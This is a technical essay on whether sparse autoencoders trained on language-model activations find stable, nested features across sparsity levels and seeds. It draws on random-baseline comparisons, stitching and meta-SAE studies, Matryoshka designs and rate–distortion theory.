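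They began with artificial 100-dimensional activations, built from 3,200 known directions with 20 active on average. They gave their SAEs the correct width and the correct L0. When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200. TopK, the fourth design, found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

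A bit count would have revealed the BatchTopK failure. At 7 bits per number, the raw activation takes 700 bits. Twenty latents take about 310 bits, even if the sender ignores their order. They explain 67% of the variance, but the leftover error still takes only about 80 bits fewer to encode than the raw activation. The exact description therefore takes roughly 930 bits, which is longer than the bit map, so this SAE fails Dennett's test. With the true directions, the 310 bits would describe nearly all of the activation.

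For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

- The random decoder had fixed random directions, and only the encoder learned.
- The restricted decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The random encoder had fixed random weights, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learned.

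They trained these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Probing measures how well the best latent, or the best five, detect a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

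| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Restricted decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the interpretability test, one language model described each latent from examples, and another used the description to guess which texts would activate it. The guesses were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the restricted decoder. The random encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 70%.

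Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the random decoder for probing and the restricted decoder for editing, and no single baseline in the table matches trained SAEs on every measure. Across all the models and layers, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

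The restricted decoder can also still learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given feature, but a lower similarity may be enough. When they tightened the restriction to 0.95, which limits the similarity with a right-angle feature to about 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.681 and the score for probing with one latent fell to 0.637. Both scores are still respectable, so freedom to learn can't fully explain the restricted decoder's performance.

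Some of the close results may reflect weak tests. On Llama, one random decoder explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited a widely used set of SAE tests and found that two should not be used and that the rest were noisy and poor at telling SAEs apart.

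The trained SAE needs fewer bits than the three baselines. All four SAEs in the table have the same width and L0, so their latents take about the same number of bits to encode. By the rough estimate used for GPT-2, the trained SAE's higher explained variance saves about 620 bits per token compared with the restricted decoder and about 1,770 compared with the random one. The latents take about 2,760 bits to encode, and they reduce the bits needed for the error by about 3,180 in the trained SAE but only about 2,550 with the restricted decoder. So the trained SAE would pass Dennett's test and all three baselines would fail. But the margins for the trained SAE and the restricted decoder are too small to rely on, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

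A real pattern in the activations may not be a feature the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. These random models have learned nothing, but their activations still depend on the input text, so the SAEs may be picking up patterns in the text. If so, a latent for French would reflect a real pattern in the data but wouldn't show that the network had learned to represent French.

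Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting the method, and they ask for tests that trained SAEs pass and random ones fail. Li (2026) reports such a test in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, though not as a reply to them. Li removed a latent's contribution from a vision model, then separately removed the contribution of the best-matching latent in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. No pairs passed when the other SAE had random directions.

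The 0% is unsurprising, because a random direction will hardly ever line up with a learned one. The other figures are more informative, since they show that separate training runs can find latents with nearly the same effect on the network. But Li used the same sparsity penalty throughout, so we can't tell from this experiment whether these latents would also appear at other sparsity levels.

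## Do different sparsity settings find the same features or different ones?

Feature sets learned at different sparsity levels might refine one another, like the two patterns in frame E, or be rivals, like the two readings of Ella. Researchers have mostly studied this by changing the width or the seed, so much of the evidence about sparsity is indirect.

### Refinement without wasted bits

Information theory defines refinement exactly. Suppose a sender transmits a coarse description of some data and later extends it to a finer one. Starting coarse adds no extra length if both the coarse description and the extended one are as short as possible for their levels of error. A source of data is successively refinable if this can be achieved for every pair of error levels. William Equitz and Thomas Cover published the condition for successive refinability in 1991.

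If a number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, saying which half it is in takes 1 bit, and then saying which quarter it is in takes 1 more. Naming the quarter directly also takes 2 bits, so giving the half first wastes nothing. With thirds, giving the half first does waste bits. Naming the third directly takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A receiver who already knows that the number is in the left half still has to learn whether it is in the left third or the middle one, which takes 0.92 bits on average. The total is 1.92 bits, about a third of a bit more than naming the third directly. Halves and thirds are both sensible ways to divide the line, but bits are wasted because the boundary between the halves falls inside the middle third.

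*Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) gives the general condition for data X, a coarse description X̂₁ and a fine description X̂₂, each as short as its level of error allows. The data are refinable at those two levels if the descriptions can be chosen so that X − X̂₂ − X̂₁ forms a Markov chain, which means that someone who knows the fine description learns nothing more about the data from the coarse one. Quarters and halves satisfy this condition because the quarter determines the half, but thirds and halves don't, because "left half" tells someone who knows only "middle third" something new.

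Gaussian data are successively refinable under squared error, and *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) lists a few other sources that are too. Symmetric Gaussian mixtures are not, but *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) cites a proof that all sources are nearly successively refinable.

The test for nesting carries over to SAEs. A sparser feature set is nested in a denser one if you can work out the sparser description from the denser one. But the theorem does not guarantee that SAEs at different sparsity levels nearly nest, because it is about the best codes of any kind, whereas an SAE has to use a fixed set of directions with non-negative coefficients. The theorem is also about bits, and two codes can be equally efficient without sharing any directions.

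### Stitching SAEs of different widths

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs by moving latents between them, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one lowers the error, the latent captures information the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added latent duplicates it.

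Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by direction. A latent is "novel" if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and otherwise it is a "reconstruction latent". Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE have a similarity of about 0.3. Both SAEs have higher error on inputs where this latent is active, but the gap is about half as big for the larger SAE. The smallest SAE's squared error averages 3.29 on these inputs and 2.70 on others, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger SAE.

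Reconstruction latents have to replace old latents instead of being added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked each one to every latent in the smaller SAE with a similarity above 0.7, then swapped each linked group as a whole. By adding novel latents and swapping groups, they moved step by step from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. Adding novel latents raised L0, swapping groups lowered it on average, and both usually reduced the error.

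Adding a novel latent is clearly a refinement. Swaps are harder to classify, because some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imagined network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE has six latents, one for each colour and shape, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE has nine, one for each combination, and uses only its "blue square" latent, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine combination latents.

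Each of these two dictionaries can be translated into the other without losing information, at least when colour and shape always appear at the same strength. An active "blue square" latent means that the object is blue and that it is square, and active "blue" and "square" latents together mean that it is a blue square. If the network can represent a strong blue with a faint square, the single "blue square" latent loses information, because it has one coefficient for both.

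### Taking latents apart with meta-SAEs

To find out how many latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German and words starting with E, among others. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

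A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, where chance was 20%. The meta-latents had much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. So the latents of a wide SAE are partly built from the latents of a narrow one.

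The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is partial. If we know that the Einstein latent is active, we can infer "scientist" and "German", but from those two alone we may not be able to tell Einstein from Max Planck. We should expect this one-way inference when one description refines another.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no SAE width gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the width to suit the task. But their GPT-2 SAEs all had the same sparsity penalty, and L0 stayed between 35 and 44, so the results show little about the effect of changing sparsity.

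### Splitting and absorption

Leask and colleagues illustrate feature splitting with a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This is a refinement, because the three latents together cover what the original covered.

Absorption is a more awkward case, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". Both should activate on "lion", for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the "lion" latent's direction also includes the "starts with L" component, that latent alone can represent both features, for a penalty of λ. The general latent then doesn't activate on "lion" but still activates on other words starting with L. *A is for Absorption* found that this happens even when all the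 underlying features are linear and sparse, provided they form a hierarchy. The resulting general latents fail to activate in cases that seem arbitrary to anyone relying on their descriptions.

Each absorbed case reduces the sparsity penalty by λ, so training favors absorption more strongly when λ is higher. A dense SAE and a sparse one could therefore both have a latent described as "starts with L", but the sparse SAE's latent would have more exceptions. Recovering the full category from the sparse SAE would require knowing which other latents had absorbed parts of it.

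Common ways of matching latents can misjudge both changes. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish latents that point in similar directions, latents that are active on the same inputs, and latents whose removal changes the output in similar ways. They prove that the similarity of two latents' directions does not constrain the similarity of their activity, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. In practice, the two measures often agree. Leask and colleagues compared them for their two smallest SAEs and found that, for pairs of latents with a directional similarity above 0.5, one measure explained 87% of the variance in the other.

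Suvorikova and colleagues show that, in an idealised model of splitting, a latent's activation similarity with each of its parts is the square root of that part's share of the latent's energy (average squared coefficient). A latent that splits into three equal parts therefore has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, though nothing has been lost. A similar calculation for a latent that loses 10% of its energy to absorption gives a similarity of √0.9, or 0.95, between the old version and the new. A comparison with a cut-off of 0.7 on activation similarity would therefore count the harmless split as a lost latent but fail to detect the harmful absorption.

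To fix this, they match whole dictionaries at once. They weight each latent in proportion to its energy, and an algorithm moves all the weight of one dictionary onto the other while keeping the total mismatch low. A split latent's weight can then be spread over its parts.

Absorption is one reason latents miss cases, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how often they do. The researchers had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent responded. They tested 1,347 accurately described latents from a Gemma SAE with a million latents. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. The misses seem to be due mostly to the latents rather than the new texts, because human raters judged 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals,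 compared with 83% of the texts that activated the latent.

Tian and colleagues also compared many SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, which includes several sparsity levels at each width. Average sensitivity fell as width increased but changed only slightly with L0. This is some evidence that moderate changes in sparsity don't greatly alter how reliable latents are. However, the latents in two SAEs could be equally reliable and still represent quite different things.

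### How much do two runs at one setting differ?

Any comparison of sparsity levels needs a baseline for how much features differ between random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) provide one in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights.

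They paired the latents one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met these criteria, and only 30% did for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but it had no counterpart in the other SAE it was compared with.

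The overlap also fell as k or the width increased, and it rose with longer training. It was higher between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. So there is no single baseline for comparing two sparsity levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SAE with k = 32 and another with k = 128 share 40% of their latents. If two runs at k = 32 share 45% and two runs at k = 128 share 38%, the change in sparsity has made no clear difference. If the two baselines are 80% and 75%, it has made a large difference.

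DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Two of these SAEs with different L0 may therefore share more features than SAEs trained from different seeds would, and comparing their overlap with the overlap between different seeds would understate the effect of sparsity.

### Are the unstable latents a real disagreement?

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the latents that fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with k = 64 and 16,384 latents, differing only in seed. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the model and width were different, and latents only needed similar decoder directions to count as a match.

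The average combines two main groups of latents, a larger one that reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller one that reappeared in almost none. Few latents fell in between. The stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens and the unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable ones still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

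Individual unstable latents didn't recur across runs, but the region of activation space they covered did. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions covering one run's unstable latents also covered those of other runs well. For example, if two features always occur together in varying proportions, any activation involving them lies in a plane. Many pairs of directions can describe that plane about equally well, so different runs may learn different pairs.

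The agreement is less striking because the regions are large. By their measure, the unstable latents of one run occupy the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and any two regions of that size overlap a good deal. Still, their result suggests that many differences between seeds are different ways of dividing the same region and matter little for prediction. The rivals in Dennett's example disagree about what Ella will do, but most unstable latents are too weak to support disagreements of that kind.

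Too little training data can also make SAEs look more different than they need to be. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 and 50 million tokens and compared each one with an SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, these were the results, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent:

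| Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

By 25 million tokens, the smaller runs reconstructed activations almost as well as the SAE trained on 500 million. So two SAEs can have nearly the same L0 and error while few of their latents match closely. Even these percentages may overstate how well SAEs with different starting weights would match. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same weights.

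### Changing the sparsity and nothing else

A direct test would be to train several SAEs at each of several sparsity levels, with the same width and plenty of data, and compare the overlap in features between levels with the overlap within them. None of the studies above did this. Paulo and Belrose varied k but matched each SAE only with another that had the same k. Ghosh and colleagues trained at several sparsity levels but also matched SAEs only within a level.

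*Position* (2025), a paper urging researchers to make SAEs more consistent, reports training SAEs with various values of k on artificial activations, each built from eight features. The SAEs recovered the features best at k = 8. With a smaller k, they merged several features into one latent or left some out. With a larger k, recovery declined more gradually, and the SAEs could learn near-duplicate latents that varied from run to run.

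Leaving a feature out is compatible with refinement, since a denser SAE can add it. Merging features is compatible only if the merged latent is a combination we can translate, like "blue square". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found mixed latents at low L0 in artificial data with correlated features. These results show that changing k can produce rival dictionaries when the data have a known set of features, but they don't show how often this happens in a language model.

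Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured how much of the total activation on each input comes from a few dominant latents. In GPT-2 SAEs, this share was higher at lower L0 in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. They ask whether stronger sparsity breaks activations into finer units or mainly suppresses the weaker latents. If it only suppressed them, the sparse description would be nested in the dense one, with only the weakest parts removed. But the share would also rise if the strong latents had changed direction to capture what the weak ones used to represent. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the latents' directions across sparsity levels.

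Matching directions leaves out which latents are active on an input, which is part of how an SAE describes it. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the set of active latents behaves like a list of properties. If it does, the latents active at "shovel" should stay active when the phrase becomes "yellow shovel", and latents for "yellow" should join them. Using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, they found that many of the noun's latents switched off instead. They changed the input and kept the SAE fixed, so this result doesn't show a difference between sparsity settings. The network itself may also represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel. But the result suggests that a richer description need not contain the simpler one, even within one dictionary. TopK SAEs can't pass this test, because k is fixed and each newly active latent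 has to replace another.

The frequent, influential latents found at different sparsity settings are more likely to be refinements of one another than rivals. These latents recur across seeds, and more than half of the latents in Leask and colleagues' second-smallest SAE had close matches in the smallest. A moderate change in sparsity is therefore unlikely to remove the frequent, influential ones. For the rarer latents, there is no good evidence that changing the sparsity causes more disagreement between SAEs than changing the seed does. The strongest evidence for rivalry is that SAEs merge features at low L0, but so far it comes mainly from artificial data.

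### SAEs that nest by design

Matryoshka SAEs avoid the problem by ordering their latents and training several nested dictionaries at once. In the version described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each dictionary consists of the latents up to some point in the order and must reconstruct the activation by itself. One configuration that Ghosh and colleagues used has 16,384 latents, with nested dictionaries of 512, 1,536, 3,584 and 7,680 latents inside it.

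This discourages absorption. If the "starts with L" latent is among the 512 and the "lion" latent comes later, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "lion" without a latent for it. Training therefore encourages the "starts with L" latent to respond to "lion" as well.

Hierarchical TopK, the method of *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), nests features across sparsity levels, whereas Matryoshka SAEs nest them across widths. It trains one dictionary to reconstruct inputs well from the largest coefficient alone, from the largest two, and so on up to a maximum K. The 32 latents that describe an input at k = 32 are then always among the 64 that describe it at k = 64, so keeping only the largest coefficients gives a sparser description.

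Neither design shows that the network's own features are nested, because training would produce a nested dictionary from any network. The error added by forcing dictionaries to nest could be more informative. It should be zero if the best dictionaries at different sparsity settings already nest. Otherwise, the forced dictionary must have a higher error at some setting. Similarly, telling someone which half of a range a number falls in, and then which third, takes more bits than giving the third alone.

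An invented example shows why a dictionary shared between two sparsity settings fits each one less well than a dictionary made for that setting. Suppose a dictionary has two latents and three tokens are equally common. "Canada" has 8 units of "country" and 5 of "North America", "Japan" has only the 8, and "Ohio" has only the 5. If both latents can be active at once, the best dictionary is "country" and "North America", which leaves no error. If only one can be active, the best dictionary tilts the "country" latent 19 degrees towards "North America", so that it fits both "Canada" and "Japan" fairly well. If the dictionary must serve both settings equally, the best tilt is about 13 degrees.

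| Dictionary | Average squared error, one active latent | Average squared error, two active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Best for one active latent | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Best for two active latents | 8.3 | 0 |
| Best compromise | 4.3 | 1.0 |

The penalty for nesting here is 0.5 at one setting and 1.0 at the other. The latent that tilts by 19 degrees still has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original, so the two would count as the same at a cut-off of 0.7.

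In real models, requiring features to nest seems to reduce reconstruction accuracy only slightly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less well than ordinary SAEs at the same L0, and hierarchical TopK reportedly preserves accuracy across sparsity levels. But this is weak evidence that the network's own features are nested. Paulo and Belrose showed, by varying the seed, that many different dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well, so one of them may be nested whatever the network's features are like. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the nested design doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. It would be better evidence if ordinary SAEs, trained separately at each sparsity level, consistently matched the nested SAE's latents more often than they matched each other's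 across seeds.

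## Does the trade-off curve itself mark out one setting?

A sharp bend in the sparsity–reconstruction frontier would give us a way to choose between SAEs without comparing their latents. If reconstruction error fell steeply as L0 rose to some value and hardly fell after that, that value would be an obvious choice. Rate–distortion theory describes an idealised version of this curve, but it gives no reason to expect such a bend.

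### The tolerated distortion is an input

Shannon's rate–distortion function is

R(D) = the lowest I(x; x̂) among all ways of producing x̂ from x with an average distortion of at most D

Here D is the limit on distortion (not the SAE's decoder matrix), and I(x; x̂) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the reconstruction x̂ provides about the data x. No code can keep distortion within D at a rate below R(D), but codes that encode many items together can get as close to R(D) as we like.

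We have to choose the distortion limit, D, ourselves. With no limit on distortion, the lowest rate is zero bits, because the receiver can always guess the average. Minimizing distortion with no limit on rate would take infinitely many digits for real-valued data.

Training with a penalty weight λ still involves this choice, because we have to choose λ. Suppose we plot distortion vertically and rate horizontally. Points with the same loss, distortion + λ × rate, lie on a straight line with slope −λ. Minimising the loss means finding the lowest such line that still touches the curve, and where they touch, a smooth curve also has slope −λ. The slope between the two "Canada" descriptions was −4, which is why the preferred one switched at λ = 4.

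For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) source with variance σ², the function has a simple formula:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), for D up to σ²

Each extra bit divides the distortion D by four. The slope of distortion against rate is therefore about −1.39 × D, so setting λ to 1.39 gives a distortion of 1, and setting it to 2.77 gives a distortion of 2. Choosing λ is the same as choosing D in different units.

Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?* (2004), make the same point about clustering, which replaces each data point with a representative of its group. They minimise distortion plus T times the information kept, so T plays the same role as λ in an SAE. They call T the temperature, by analogy with physics. Lowering T produces more clusters, which keep more information and reduce distortion. They conclude that there is "no optimal temperature" and so no optimal number of clusters.

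Some settings can't be reached with any λ. Shannon's curve never bulges upwards, so a sliding line can touch every part of it, but an SAE's frontier may not have this shape. Mencattini and colleagues get a staircase when they require every latent to be monosemantic. Suppose the best two-, three- and four-latent descriptions have errors of 11, 8 and 3. The three-latent description beats the two-latent one only if λ is below 3, and beats the four-latent one only if λ is above 5, so no λ selects it. A trainer could still get it by fixing k at 3. Whether any λ selects a description doesn't determine whether the description is right.

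### The search for a knee

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs with a range of sparsity penalties and plotted the unexplained share of the variance against the average number of active latents, looking for a point that stood out. The curve was consistently smooth. They took the lack of a "bump" or "knee" as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into sparse directions, but said that many more experiments were needed to confirm this. Their SAEs were small by later standards, trained on 5 to 50 million activations.

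Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from its interpretability team, describes a similar search in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The team hoped to find an "elbow" in the error as they varied the sparsity or the number of latents, but found none. Low error required either about as many latents as images or many active latents per image. Still, the latents often looked interpretable, with several for different ways of drawing the same digit.

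Later curves for language models don't settle whether the trade-off marks out one setting. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that is smooth in k to their GPT-4 SAEs, but a smooth formula could miss a small corner in the data.

### Why a knee is weak evidence

Whether a curve appears to have a knee depends partly on how we draw it. For a Gaussian source, the first bit removes 75% of the variance, the next 19%, and the one after that 5%. On ordinary axes, the curve falls steeply and then flattens, so one or two bits can look like a natural place to stop. If we plot distortion on a logarithmic scale, the same curve is a straight line.

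Even on ordinary axes, the knee moves when we plot more of the curve. One common method puts the knee at the point farthest from the straight line joining the curve's two ends. For the Gaussian source, the knee is then at 0.78 bits if the plot runs from 0 to 2 bits, at 1.24 if it runs to 4, and at 1.74 if it runs to 8. But a true corner, where the slope jumps, stays in place under any smooth change of axes. Finding that a curve has no corner is therefore more informative than finding that it has no obvious bend.

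But the best code can change in an important way at a point where the curve has no corner. Suppose the data consist of two independent Gaussian numbers, a strong one with variance 4 and a weak one with variance 1, and distortion is their total squared error. Each bit used to describe a number removes three quarters of its remaining error, so the best code gives each bit to the number with more error left. At first, every bit goes to the strong number. Once its error has fallen to 1, the code starts describing the weak number too, dividing further bits equally between them.

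| Total distortion | Bits on the strong number | Bits on the weak number | Total rate | λ that selects this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.55 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |

When the total distortion D is above 2, the rate is ½ log₂(4/(D − 1)), and the code encodes only the strong number. Below 2, the rate is log₂(4/D), and the code encodes both numbers. At D = 2, both formulas give 1 bit and a slope of −0.72 bits per unit of distortion. The change shows up only in how fast the slope varies, which halves as D falls below 2. Detecting that in a set of trained SAEs would take very precise measurements, and differences between seeds could easily hide it.

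So the smooth curves that Cunningham and colleagues found don't rule out a special point. But the example doesn't favour a single correct setting either. A source with 768 such components, all of different strengths, would have 767 points where another component enters the description after the first, and nothing would make one of them the right place to stop.

A long gap between these points would give someone with no idea which λ to use some reason to prefer the description that is best throughout the gap. With variances of 4 and 1, describing only the strong number is best for every λ between 1.39 and 5.55, a factor of 4. With variances of 4 and 0.01, the range would span a factor of 400. We can't tell from the frontier alone whether an SAE has such a gap, so we would have to train at many values of λ and check whether the latents themselves stay the same over a wide range.

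### Sparse data without a knee

The Gaussian example has no sparse features. When each activation really is a sum of a definite number of them, whether the curve has a corner depends on the type of SAE. Suppose each token has between 4 and 12 features, with each number equally common, so that the true average L0 is 8. Suppose also that the features are at right angles to each other, that each one present adds 1 unit of squared length, and that the SAE has exactly the right dictionary.

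In a TopK SAE, which uses the same number of latents on every token, raising k from 7 to 8 removes 0.56 units of error on average, and raising it from 8 to 9 removes 0.44. The benefit shrinks steadily between 4 and 12, so the curve has no corner at 8. A BatchTopK SAE can vary the number of latents to suit each token. Each added unit of L0 then removes a full unit of error until L0 reaches 8, and none after that, so the curve has a sharp corner in the right place. If the features also varied in strength, the corner would be less sharp, because the weakest latents would be added last.

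The frontier may also not pass through the correct dictionary. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, when L0 is too low, an SAE with the correct dictionary reconstructs worse than one whose latents mix correlated features. Because the frontier shows the lowest error that any dictionary achieves, mixing would lower the curve to the left of the corner and make the corner harder to see. They call the tradeoff misleading for this reason and use a separate measure to look for the correct L0, though for some layers that measure is also nearly flat over a wide range.

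### The bounce at the correct dictionary size

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) does report a visible mark in artificial data, on a different kind of curve. It suggests defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", where a factorization is a dictionary together with the coefficients that rebuild every activation from it. To measure simplicity, the researchers sorted the numbers in each part into a histogram with 100 bins, counted the bits needed to encode each number given how common its bin was, and added up the bits. A larger dictionary takes more bits, but it may allow sparser coefficients, which take fewer.

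They made sparse vectors with a known number of features, randomly projected them into 32 dimensions, and tried to recover the features. They used a classic dictionary-learning method, not an SAE, and varied both the L1 penalty and the dictionary size. When they plotted squared error against total information, the curve "bounced" at the true number of features. The solutions with the correct dictionary size formed the frontier and best matched the true features.

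Unlike Shannon's rate, this total includes the dictionary, so adding latents can eventually increase it. If the sender and receiver already share the dictionary, a larger one only requires longer labels for the latents. However, the result singles out a dictionary size, not a sparsity level. Solutions of that size can still have different L1 penalties and different errors. Someone still has to choose among these solutions because the researchers kept error on its own axis instead of converting it to bits.

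The team asked readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. They thought finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". Five months later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported trying an information measure on SAEs for a small one-layer language model. They had hoped the best SAE would minimise the total information of the autoencoder and the data. But this total didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were. Some SAEs with hundreds of active latents and a low error had a lower total than sparser SAEs with a higher error. Bricken and colleagues went back to inspecting latents by hand, checking how often they were active, measuring the error, and testing on toy models.

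They don't quite report looking for the bounce and finding none. Low interpretability at the minimum could mean that the minimum is in the wrong place, or that people's impressions of the latents are a poor guide. To test for a bounce properly, someone would have to train SAEs at many widths and penalties on the same activations, and check that any bounce stays in the same place when the number of histogram bins changes.

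The network would also need to have a fairly definite number of features. Bricken and colleagues conjecture an ideal set of features, many of which form tight clusters that a small dictionary summarises with a few broader latents. They say this would make finding the "correct number of features" less important than it first seems. If the clusters contained smaller clusters, and so on, there might be several weak bounces or none.

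### How many clusters the data can support

Still and Bialek found a different kind of limit, which comes from having limited data. With unlimited data, a finer clustering always captures more detail, but in a finite sample some of that detail is due to chance, and past some point additional clusters fit only sampling noise.

They worked with the information bottleneck, a method that replaces distortion with information about a second variable. One might group words, for example, so that the groups reveal as much as possible about the next word. When we estimate this information from a limited sample, chance patterns inflate it. If each item belongs to exactly one cluster, the estimate is too high by about

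(number of bins × number of clusters) / (2 × ln 2 × number of observations)

bits, where the bins are the ones used to record the second variable. Each new cluster tends to add less information than the one before, but this correction grows at a constant rate. The corrected information therefore reaches a peak or levels off, and the peak gives the largest number of clusters the data support.

They tested this on 50 artificial objects. Each object's measurements came from one of five bell curves with the same mean but different spreads, and were sorted into 100 bins. The peak was at four clusters with 100 measurements per object, and at five, the correct number, with 200 or more. The formula's penalty for each cluster falls from 0.014 bits with 100 measurements per object to about 0.0003 bits with 5,000.

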